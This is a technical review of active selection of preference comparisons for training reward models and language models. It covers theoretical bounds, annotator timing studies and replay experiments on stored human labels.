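Researchers training language models took ensemble selection from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their algorithm generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels, predicted the winner of each pair, and the algorithm kept the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

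To test ensemble selection, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice and left the rest of the training the same. A simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward provided 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per game. The results were mixed, and ensemble selection made performance worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and thought that a rule should ideally estimate how valuable each answer would be.

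Three models give only a very rough estimate of variance, and the curves averaged just five runs for robotics and three for the games. The simulated labeller made no errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rule works when human labels are noisy. Google DeepMind later built a more elaborate ensemble for language models, which a later section covers.

The timing of labels had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Step 1 of the loop therefore needs fresh candidates from the current model, whatever the selection rule.

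### What Das and colleagues proved

Das and colleagues measure success by the worst prompt. After $T$ labels, the trained model picks the response it scores highest for each prompt, and the suboptimality gap is

$$R(T)=\max_x\Big[\max_y r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,\hat y(x))\Big]$$

where $r^*$ is the true score and $\hat y(x)$ the chosen response. They prove three results about this quantity.

Das and colleagues (2024) show, in an earlier version of their paper, that drawing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has two features and two responses per prompt. In all but one of $N$ prompts, the better response's features differ from the other's by $z_g=(1,0)$. In the remaining prompt, the difference is $z_b=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\theta^*=\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response scores $\alpha/2$ higher on every prompt. A random sample much smaller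 than $N$ will probably miss the one different prompt. If it does, and every label favours the better response, the best-fitting weights are $(\alpha,0)$, which rank the worse response higher on that prompt.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the construction sets $\alpha$ to about 18.4, and the error occurs with probability 98%. When it occurs, the model loses 9.2 points of score on the odd prompt. APO would label that prompt within its first two comparisons, because the common prompts provide no information about the second feature. But the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001, so the theorem matters most to a developer who worries about rare prompts where errors have serious consequences.

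The second result limits every selection rule. For any algorithm, some set of true weights makes the expected gap at least of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt T}$$

In the proof, every weight is either $+1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. These weights are so small that $T$ labels can't reliably determine their signs, and each wrong sign adds to the loss. Halving the resulting bound on the loss takes four times as many labels, so choosing comparisons cleverly can't improve the worst-case rate.

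The proof gives a constant of about 0.3. Liu and colleagues report that the last-layer representation in LLaMA 7B, an older language model, has 4,096 features. With these values, reducing the bound to one point of score would take about 1.5 million labels. Developers have trained useful reward models with far fewer labels, which suggests that real preferences are much easier to learn than this worst case.

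The third result is that, with high probability, APO's gap is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds because APO always labels the pair with the widest confidence interval, so the interval for any other pair, including the one that decides the final loss, is no wider. Each label also narrows the ellipsoid in its own direction, which limits how often APO can select a pair with a wide interval.

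The factor $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/[p(1-p)]$. If all pairs are evenly matched, $\kappa$ is 4 and multiplies the bound by 2. If score gaps can reach 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and multiplies the bound by about 150. Das and colleagues suspect that this dependence is unavoidable and that a better proof would add it to the lower bound.

### A guarantee that favours near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different target. They want the reward model to predict the right winner for every pair in the pool, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For this purpose, a wide confidence interval doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero. Their simpler algorithm labels the pair with the largest value of

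$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the interval for the score gap. The value is positive only while the interval includes zero. Three made-up pairs show how this differs from the other rules:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Half-width minus gap | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | APO |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Zhao and Jun |
| E | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Closeness to a tie |

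The fuller guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm. Let $w$ give the share of labels that each pair receives, and let $F_w$ be the resulting average information per label. The difficulty of a problem is

$$\rho^*=\min_w\max_z\frac{z^\top F_w^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

For a single pair with gap $g$, this equals $1/[p(1-p)g^2]$, which is about 5 at a gap of 1 and about 400 at a gap of 0.1. Near-ties need the most labels, so an efficient algorithm uses most of its labels on them or on pairs that share their features. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and other terms. They also prove a lower bound that applies to any algorithm. $\rho^*$ is at most 1.4 times the main term of that bound if no true gap exceeds 2.2, and at most about 2,750 times if gaps can reach 10.

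They also work through a case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where every gap is 1 except one, which is $\varepsilon$. APO spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$. The simpler near-tie algorithm stops labeling a pair once its winner is clear, and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200. The reduction in labels is large, but it comes from settling a pair on which annotators would split 52.5% to 47.5%, and a developer who got that pair wrong would lose only 0.1 points of score.

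The other terms in the guarantee are also far from practical. The more complicated algorithm begins with a warm-up round, which by the paper's formula needs more than five million labels for 100 pairs with 15 features at 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun used 75 in their own simulation of that size. The proof also requires a second label for every comparison from the main rounds, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs.

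The same simulation showed why closeness to a tie is a poor rule by itself. Forty of the 100 pairs had small gaps and shared a direction in their features, and the tie rule concentrated on them. It left wide intervals around many easy pairs and did much worse than every other method, including random choice. The practical version of the more complicated algorithm did best. However, the simulation scored each method by the share of pairs whose interval excluded zero. That algorithm is designed to increase this share, so the comparison favoured it somewhat.

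### Where the assumptions fail for large networks

The main guarantees for APO and for the near-tie algorithm both assume that the reward model's score is a linear function of fixed features. This holds if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a last layer, as Zhao and Jun do in their tests on real preference data. But developers usually train the whole network, which Das and colleagues accept is necessary in practice. The feature differences $z$ then change with every refit, while $F$ still includes differences computed from the old features, so a pair that looked well covered may have become uncertain again.

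Both analyses also assume that the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every label is an independent draw. Under these assumptions, intervals narrow as labels accumulate, but if annotators share a taste for long answers, the intervals will narrow around the wrong scores. Selection may make this worse. A model with the wrong form can't fit every pair, and selected labels favour the unusual pairs that the rule picked over the typical pairs that random labels would favour. The near-tie guarantee also excludes exact ties, on which its algorithm could keep requesting labels forever.

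Das and colleagues prove another bound that doesn't assume linear scores or the Bradley-Terry model. It does assume that the true preferences belong to a known class of functions, and it grows with the size of that class, so it is probably too loose to be useful for a network flexible enough to fit almost any set of labels. Their lower bound still holds for any network that can represent every linear score. The hard linear cases are among those the network might have to learn, so in the worst case it needs at least as many labels as a linear model.

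*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that many papers propose one version of an algorithm to analyse and another for practical use, so the theorems often don't cover the algorithm that researchers run. The practical version of APO, for example, selects comparisons in batches and drops the factor $p(1-p)$ from $F$ to save computation. If the features are fixed, its choices then don't depend on the labels, and a developer could pick every comparison before paying for the first label. This avoids waiting for annotators, but their answers can't inform later choices.

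### Three goals that call for different pairs

A developer may want accurate scores for all responses, the best response to each prompt, or pairs that improve the language model when it trains on them directly. The choice of goal can change which comparison to buy. Suppose the reward model has scored four responses to a prompt, with independent errors:

| Response | Estimated score | Standard error |
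|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Q | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| S | −2.0 | 1.5 |

To get accurate scores, the developer should compare R with S. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.1, the largest of any pair, and both APO and D-optimal design would choose this pair. But labeling it would barely help identify the best response. To do that, the developer should compare P with Q, because Q has about a 32% chance of being better than P, while R has only about a 2.5% chance.

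Neither choice is obviously good for DPO, which trains the language model on the label itself. At the estimated scores, annotators would choose Q over P about 45% of the time, so the label could easily push the model towards the slightly worse response. They would choose P over S more than 99% of the time, so that label provides little information about the scores but gives the language model an almost certainly correct example. It helps most if the language model still favours S, because DPO makes only a small update when the model already has the pair in the right order. Some selection rules seek large quality gaps for this reason, and later experiments with AI labellers test them.

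The theoretical results also differ in their goals. Das and colleagues count only the loss from failing to choose the best response. Zhao and Jun object that a reward model can succeed by that measure while confusing the second-best response with the third. Their target counts every pair equally, however small the gap between the two responses. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* bounds errors in predicted scores and errors in ranking separately. Mutual information does not depend on what the developer will do with the model. Houlsby and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the later use is unknown, but a rule based on mutual information may use labels on distinctions that never affect the language model.

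Das and colleagues point out that an accurate reward model is sufficient but not necessary for training a good language model. Training mainly requires reliable scores for the responses the language model is likely to write, and those responses change during training. Zhao and Jun leave open how much improving a reward model improves the language model trained with it.

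## Timing studies of human annotators

A developer who pays annotators by the hour needs to know how long each kind of label takes. A single comparison took an average of about one minute in one recent study and about seven minutes in another. Much of the gap probably comes from how much the annotators had to read.

### One minute or seven

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional in-house annotators as they compared pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Each pair followed a conversation of three to five turns. The annotators made 2,100 judgements on helpfulness and 2,100 on harmlessness, and could also answer "neutral". Software measured the time from the start of an item to the final choice, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds. Judgements took a mean of 57.4 seconds for helpfulness (median 47) and 56.2 seconds for harmlessness (median 48).

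A usable preference label probably takes longer than the recorded time per judgement. The software may treat annotators as idle when they read for more than 30 seconds without touching the mouse. Annotators also answered "neutral" in 31% of the helpfulness judgements and 44% of the harmlessness ones, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can only use judgements that pick a winner. If only those judgements count as labels, each label took about 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness.

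CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, report 419 seconds per comparison. Their four annotators compared long responses by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, which were meant to be challenging. The researchers logged the time spent on each item and dropped times that differed from the median by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range.

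Collecting 100,000 labels takes about 1,600 hours at 57 seconds each and about 11,600 hours at 419 seconds each. Gleave and Irving's estimate of four years' work, which assumed five minutes per label, lies between the two. At a wage of 15 dollars an hour, the annotator's time would cost about 24 cents per label in the first study and 1.75 dollars in the second, before the data company adds its share.

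Asking for a comparison instead of a score doesn't necessarily save time. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people answer ten questions of each kind about image captions and timed each answer. Rating one caption from 1 to 5 took 10.2 seconds on average, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.5 seconds. The difference wasn't significant, and four of the eight people were faster at rating. Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison involves about twice as much reading, so the decision itself may well be quicker. They also cite a study of paintings, which need no reading, where comparisons took about 60% less time than ratings.

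### Marking passages during the reading

If annotators spend most of their time reading, a developer could ask them for more information about what they have just read. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose the better of two responses, highlight the passages they liked or disliked in both, and tick boxes to give reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the comparison alone.

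Annotators marked about five passages per response, nearly all of which they disliked, and ticked about four boxes for each. This added only 36 seconds across both responses, or about 3.5 seconds per passage, including the boxes. People can hardly work that fast, so the marking must have replaced some of the time they would otherwise have spent deciding between the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the comparison already required careful reading and some implicit reasoning about preferences.

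Annotators take far longer to give reasons when they do so afterwards. He and colleagues showed their annotators a replay of their own actions and asked them to explain each judgement aloud, which added 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness. The researchers then gave language models a few of one person's past judgements and had them predict that person's next one. Adding the explanations raised average accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness. An annotator could have given about six plain judgements in the time that one explained judgement took. But accuracy improved little after four examples, so more plain judgements wouldn't have been a good substitute.

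In the study of marked passages, Llama 3.1 8B used the annotations to rewrite its own responses, fixing one disliked passage at a time from start to finish. Each version formed a training pair with the next, with the later one counted as preferred. A response with three disliked passages therefore gives four versions and three pairs. Responses averaged 4.7 disliked passages, so two responses yield 9.4 synthetic pairs. The annotator's own comparison brings the total to 10.4, or one pair for every 44 seconds of human time.

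CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and compared the resulting models by Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. Four people judged 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
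|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two responses compared by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original response and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original response and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the successive versions scored 169 points above the one trained on ordinary comparisons, equivalent to a win rate of about 73%. The 95% interval for this lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were so few human judgements. The two training procedures also differed, in that the models in the last four rows were trained on the finished rewrites before learning from pairs. That step alone left the score almost unchanged at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the lead.

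In the last two rows, using 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added 14 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The gain came almost entirely from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs. A developer who counted each synthetic pair as a label would greatly overstate the saving.

The 10.4 pairs from one reading aren't worth 10.4 independent labels because, like the pairs in a ranking, they all reflect one person's taste on one prompt. Neighbouring pairs also share most of their text, and each intermediate version appears once as the winner and once as the loser. Most importantly, nobody compared the two versions in a pair. The annotator disliked a passage, and the researchers assumed that the model's rewrite improved the response. CH-Wang and colleagues note that an intermediate version may be worse than the original, because a half-edited response can be inconsistent in style or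 purpose. Such data don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which every pair is a noisy human choice.

These pairs give information that an ordinary label lacks, because a pair that differs in one passage shows what the annotator objected to. But they can be hard to train on because the two versions are so similar. Ordinary DPO sometimes failed completely on the successive versions, and the researchers used a related loss designed for such pairs.

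### When a ranking pays per minute

Ranking also gets more information from one reading, but sorting takes time of its own. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed this with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants saw sets of two to eight words. In one task they picked the most positive word and labelled it positive or negative. In the other they ranked all the words and placed a bar between the positive and negative ones. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had response times from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. For $n$ words, the best-fitting lines in seconds were

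$$t_{\text{best}}=4.01+0.63\,n,\qquad t_{\text{rank}}=-0.32+4.41\,n$$

An extra word thus adds seven times as much time to ranking as to picking the best. The lines describe only averages. Set size explained 37% of the variation in ranking times and 11% in picking times.

The table combines these times with the earlier formulas. Under those formulas, a full ranking of $K$ equally good items is worth $2(K-H_K)$ independent comparisons, and a choice of the best item is worth $2(1-1/K)$.

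| Words shown | Seconds to rank all | Comparisons' worth per minute | Seconds to pick the best | Comparisons' worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 18.1 | 9.1 | 11.6 |

The quickest way to collect a single pairwise comparison is to have people pick the better of two words, which gives 11.4 comparisons a minute. Ranking three words gives slightly fewer comparisons a minute, and ranking four gives slightly more. Ranking five or more words also gives more than any version of picking the best word. These figures somewhat understate the relative speed of ranking, because participants in that task also had to sort all the words into positive and negative, while in the picking task they labelled only one.

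Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did their own calculation, which also counts the information in those positive and negative labels. By this measure, ranking beat picking at every set size, and picking worked best with three words. They then simulated annotators from stored ratings of words and trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones. Reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 actively selected labels on single words but 191 rankings of four, a reduction of 85%. At the measured speeds, the labels would take about 95 minutes and the rankings 55, so the saving in time is 42%. Picking the best or worst of four words took 468 rounds and about 51 minutes, less time than ranking despite more than twice as many questions. When the researchers used the format they estimated to give the most information per second, a ranking of ten words, they cut the time by more than 57%. Nobody in the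 timing study had ranked ten words, so this figure depends on extending the fitted line beyond the data.

In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018), 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked New York hotels, whose listings take longer to read than single words. Each listing gave a guest rating, a price and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. The researchers recorded how long each worker took to drag the hotels into order and submit the answer. One group of 202 workers ranked sets of two to ten hotels in full, and the fitted time for $n$ hotels was $5.33\,n$ seconds. Because this time is proportional to the number of hotels, every longer ranking gives more information per minute than a ranking of two, about 1.9 times as much for four hotels and 2.8 times for ten.

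The other 206 workers always saw ten hotels but ranked only their top $k$, which took $32.25+1.38\,k$ seconds, or 1.38 seconds for each additional place. Naming the single best hotel took about 34 seconds and was worth 1.8 comparisons. Ranking the top nine, which settles the whole order, took another 11 seconds and was worth about 12 more comparisons. Zhao and colleagues think the workers spent most of their time reading the listings and forming preferences, which they had to do regardless of $k$.

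Using these costs, the researchers simulated a system that could ask for a pairwise comparison, the best of ten or a full ranking of ten, and always chose the question that gave the most information per dollar. When it measured information by D-optimal design, it almost always asked for full rankings. Under another rule, it reached the same error as random questioning for 20% to 24% less money. But the simulated answers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the lower places in a ranking were as reliable as the model predicts. Real workers may sort the last few hotels carelessly, especially at the study's average pay of $3.16 an hour.

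None of these studies timed people ranking long responses. By the information formula, a ranking of four responses is worthwhile if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one comparison. That limit would be about three and a half minutes for the conversations that He and colleagues used, and 27 minutes for the long answers about documents. If the time grew in proportion to the number of responses, rankings of four would take about two minutes and 14 minutes, well within the limits. The annotator would also read the conversation or document once instead of several times. But four long answers are hard to keep in mind, and people may have to reread them for every decision. A developer could check whether rankings are worthwhile for a particular project by timing annotators in a small pilot.

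### Whether close calls take longer

Active selection often picks pairs that the reward model can't separate, and people may be slow to judge them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested a similar idea by timing people on sets of words that their selection algorithm had chosen in its first five rounds, around round 200 and around round 1,000. They expected the later sets to be harder, but response times did not differ between the three stages once they accounted for the number of words.

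The caption results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Two captions for the same image were on average 1.2 points apart on the five-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for pairs that involved two different images. People took about 9.5 seconds on both kinds of pair, but the same-image pairs had only one image to look at, which may have hidden some extra thinking time.

Psychologists have often found that people tend to make simple choices faster when their preference is stronger. If that also holds for comparisons of language model responses, then selected comparisons take longer to label than random ones. Annotators' response times would also indicate the size of the gap between two scores, without any extra labeling.

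### Learning from the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) pairs each label with a signal of how strong the preference was, such as response time, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps.

Response times are hard to compare between people because one annotator may read faster than another. The method therefore divides the labels into groups within which response times should be roughly comparable, such as all labels by one person. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and ignores how many seconds separate them. It treats this order as a Plackett-Luce ranking in which each item is a whole comparison, scored by the gap $g$ between the preferred and the rejected response. The method also adds an item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of the ranking, so that the model learns to keep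 every gap positive.

Suppose a group holds one fast and one slow comparison, and the reward model gives the fast one a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1. With the extra item at zero, these are the scores of A, B and C in the earlier ranking example, so the observed order has probability 0.486 and the loss is 0.72. If the fast comparison has the gap of 1 and the slow one the gap of 2, the probability falls to 0.216 and the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, because the predicted winners and the pair of gaps are the same. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix in labels that have no strength signal.

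Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items with known scores. A simulated labeller supplied the choices and response times, and some groups of labels were slower than others. The reward model, a small neural network, needed 61% to 83% of the data to match Bradley-Terry training on the full set, making it 1.2 to 1.6 times as data-efficient. Performance dropped when the researchers shuffled the response times, which confirms that the times carried the useful information.

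They then used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences with 5,323 prompts and 10,461 different responses. It has four judgements for each pair of responses, made by a pool of 227 crowdworkers, and records how long each judgement took and whether the worker's preference was slight or clear. They trained reward models with different signals of preference strength and tested them on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They repeated the training 30 times, dividing the data differently each time.

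Real response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation procedure may be the reason, because workers also had to state the strength of their preference, judge several qualities individually and write a justification. Reading time could also be a problem. If someone spends most of a minute reading, a few seconds of hesitation will be hard to detect, and the time spent reading a long response will be mistaken for difficulty in choosing.

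Using the workers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Such reports do seem to contain some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons a second time. They chose the same response in 74% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could also be partly luck.

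Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair was the signal that worked. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training, and the reward model reached Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, a data efficiency gain of about 1.4. Agreement costs nothing extra for a developer who already collects four judgements per pair, but it is expensive for one who normally buys a single judgement, because they would need 280 judgements in place of every 100. The same money could instead buy labels on almost three times as many different pairs.

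## Tests of selection on stored human labels

Researchers can test a selection rule without hiring annotators by using a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels and use the rule to pick comparisons one at a time. After each pick, they reveal the stored label and add it to the training data. As a baseline, a second run picks comparisons at random from the same dataset and stops at the same number of labels.

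The labels in such a replay contain human noise, including mistakes and differences of taste, which the theorems model as random draws from a Bradley-Terry model. Replays are also easy to repeat with several random seeds, so researchers can see how much of a difference between runs is due to chance. They can then test each finished reward model on human labels that neither run used.

In a replay, the selection rule can choose only from pairs that people have already labelled. Gleave and Irving warn that a replay may therefore understate the benefit of selection, since an algorithm that could create new pairs of summaries might find more informative ones. A replay can also overstate the benefit, because the annotators who labelled the close pairs saw them mixed in with easy ones. People who get mostly close pairs may tire or start guessing, and the stored labels don't reflect that.

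### A reward model that gained nothing from selection

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to actively select human feedback when fine-tuning a language model. They tested selection on stored summarisation comparisons from 2020, mostly about Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. Their reward model was a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 417 million parameters. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a selection rule to pick one, until the model had 4,096 labels, or about 4% of the training set.

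The tests covered three selection rules. The first picked the comparison closest to a tie, and the second picked the one with the largest ensemble variance. The third, a version of Thompson sampling, drew one member of the ensemble at random and picked the comparison for which that member predicted the highest score.

None of the three did significantly better than random choice over five seeds. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and when the researchers tested the reward models on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the training data.

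The experiment could still have missed a useful gain. When Gleave and Irving trained the same model on the full training set, it agreed with held-out human labels 61.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of 3 points either way. If the runs with 4,096 labels varied as much between seeds, two rules would have to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant. Guessing gives 50%, so the four and a half doublings from 4,096 labels to 92,858 can add at most 11.8 points in total, or an average of 2.6 points each. A rule that halved the number of labels needed could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

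### Whether disagreement reveals error

Gleave and Irving blame the tie rule's failure on comparisons where people are split. They think the problem is especially bad in this dataset, because the noise in the labels varies a lot between comparisons and is often large enough to obscure the model's ignorance. An ensemble should avoid this problem, so its failure needs another explanation. Its estimates of ignorance could have been poor, or the rules could have made bad use of good estimates. The comparisons could also have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped.

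To check the estimates, the researchers needed a labeller whose true probabilities they knew, so they simulated one. They trained a reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. If the model gave the first summary a 70% chance of being preferred, the simulated labeller chose that summary 70% of the time. The researchers then trained ensembles on part of these labels and measured, for every comparison, how far the ensemble's average prediction was from the true probability and how much its members disagreed.

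Disagreement within an ensemble was a weak predictor of error. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for one of 42, which was the best result. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error.

A rough calculation suggests that selecting by disagreement would favour comparisons that the model gets wrong, but not by much. If error and disagreement are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an expected error about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations above average. Selecting with a perfect measure of error would raise this to about 1.8.

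Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike. All of them started from the same pretrained model and differed at first only in a randomly initialised last layer. Each then trained on a random half of the comparisons, with every comparison in that half counted twice. Members that start out this similar can easily make the same mistakes. A developer can't simply give up the shared pretrained model, because it lets a reward model learn from a few thousand labels. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately. Extrapolating from their results, they add that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough.

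The researchers doubted that the rule alone explained the poor result, because by their count ensemble variance had helped on about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in the 2017 experiments. They had tested only summarisation, and thought random choice might be unusually hard to beat on such a narrow task.

### Selection by Sharpe ratio

*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) did report a gain in a later replay of human choices. Its method selects comparisons for DPO using the Sharpe ratio, which investors calculate by dividing an investment's average return by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of risk. Here the "return" is the size of the update that a label would cause in the language model.

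The update can have one of two sizes, depending on which answer the person gives. As in reward model training, the size is proportional to the probability that the language model gave to the opposite answer. If the language model implies a score gap $g$ of 1, the two sizes are 0.27 and 0.73. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.23, so the Sharpe ratio is 2.2.

That calculation treats both answers as equally likely, as the version called SHARP does. A second version, W-SHARP, weights each answer by its predicted probability. The updates also contain a factor for how differently the two responses would change the model's parameters, but this factor is the same for both answers and cancels from the ratio. The published formulas then simplify to

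$$\text{SHARP: } \frac{1}{\tanh(|g|/2)}\qquad\qquad \text{W-SHARP: } \frac{1}{\sinh(|g|/2)}$$

Both expressions fall steadily as the gap widens, so for the same model, both versions rank the pairs identically, with the smallest gap first. Both are therefore equivalent to the closeness-to-a-tie rule. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly and suggested that the predicted probabilities might not be necessary, but the identical ranking is a simpler explanation.

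The experiment used two datasets of human choices: Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Stanford Human Preferences, where preferences are inferred from Reddit users' votes on comments. At each step, the rule chose 64 of 384 pairs, the program revealed their stored labels, and the model made one DPO update. Training stopped after 28,672 labels, less than 18% of the available pairs. The random baseline was ordinary DPO with the same settings.

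The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on each dataset. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the responses people had preferred in the dataset, judging each pair in both orders. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, selection raised the win rate by at most 5%. The researchers don't state how many random seeds they used.

Surprisingly, a tie rule worked here although it had failed for Gleave and Irving. This may be because a small gap has a different meaning in DPO. The implied score measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so every gap is exactly zero before training. Later, a gap near zero can mean either that the two responses are equally good or that training has hardly affected the pair yet. A rule that picks small gaps may therefore select unfamiliar material, much as a rule based on epistemic uncertainty would.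 Belakaria and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Two tests that used a reward model as the labeller

Two other positive results start from human datasets but take their labels from a model. The first comes from *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*. *Active Reward Modeling* used ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Public reward models, which the paper calls "golden", supplied both the labels and the standard for judging the results.

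The reward model being trained was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each prompt and response. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs from their responses. The researchers then used the rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, depending on the experiment, and retrained the network.

D-optimal design, applied to the features in the network's last layer, performed best. To avoid searching through every possible batch, Shen and colleagues imagine labelling all 20,000 candidates and calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if one pair lost some of its weight. They then take the pairs with the highest $p(1-p)\,z^\top F^{-1}z$, where $F$ now sums over the whole pool. Pairs that differ from the rest of the pool score highly. But each pair is scored only once, so the score doesn't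 account for similarity between the chosen pairs. This may be one reason D-optimal design worked better in small batches.

A second version also counts the information from labels collected in earlier rounds. The paper compares these two versions with random choice and five other rules, including closeness to a tie and a batch form of mutual information. Over five seeds, the two D-optimal versions ranked 500 responses to each test prompt more accurately than the other methods and were better at finding the best of the 500. Their results also varied less. The paper shows the advantage only as curves and gives no figure for the labels saved.

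Under the approximation in the section on selection rules, mutual information and D-optimal design should choose nearly the same pairs, but in practice mutual information did worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because it requires estimating uncertainty for the whole network, while D-optimal design treats everything below the last layer as fixed.

All the rules generally improved when the labeller could compare responses to different prompts, and the tie rule improved most. This finding is hard to apply to people, who may have no sensible way to choose between a recipe and a piece of tax advice. A golden reward model can compare them as easily as two recipes because it scores every response.

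In the second test, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of rule from the last layer to the language model itself. It uses APO's formula, but $z$ becomes the difference between two gradients, one for each response. Each gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to raise that response's implied score. The rule therefore selects pairs that would move the model in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. It updates its record of covered directions after every pick, so it avoids near-duplicates within a batch.

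A language model has far too many parameters for this, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also rescale all gradients to the same length, because otherwise response length affects the rule's choices. The supporting theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof for the transformers that language models use. Liu and colleagues note more generally that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate such local approximations are for deep reward models.

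The tests used Reddit summaries and WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the rule selected 50 of them. The responses were new and had no stored human labels, so a public reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the labels. The same reward model then scored the trained model's answers to 100 prompts.

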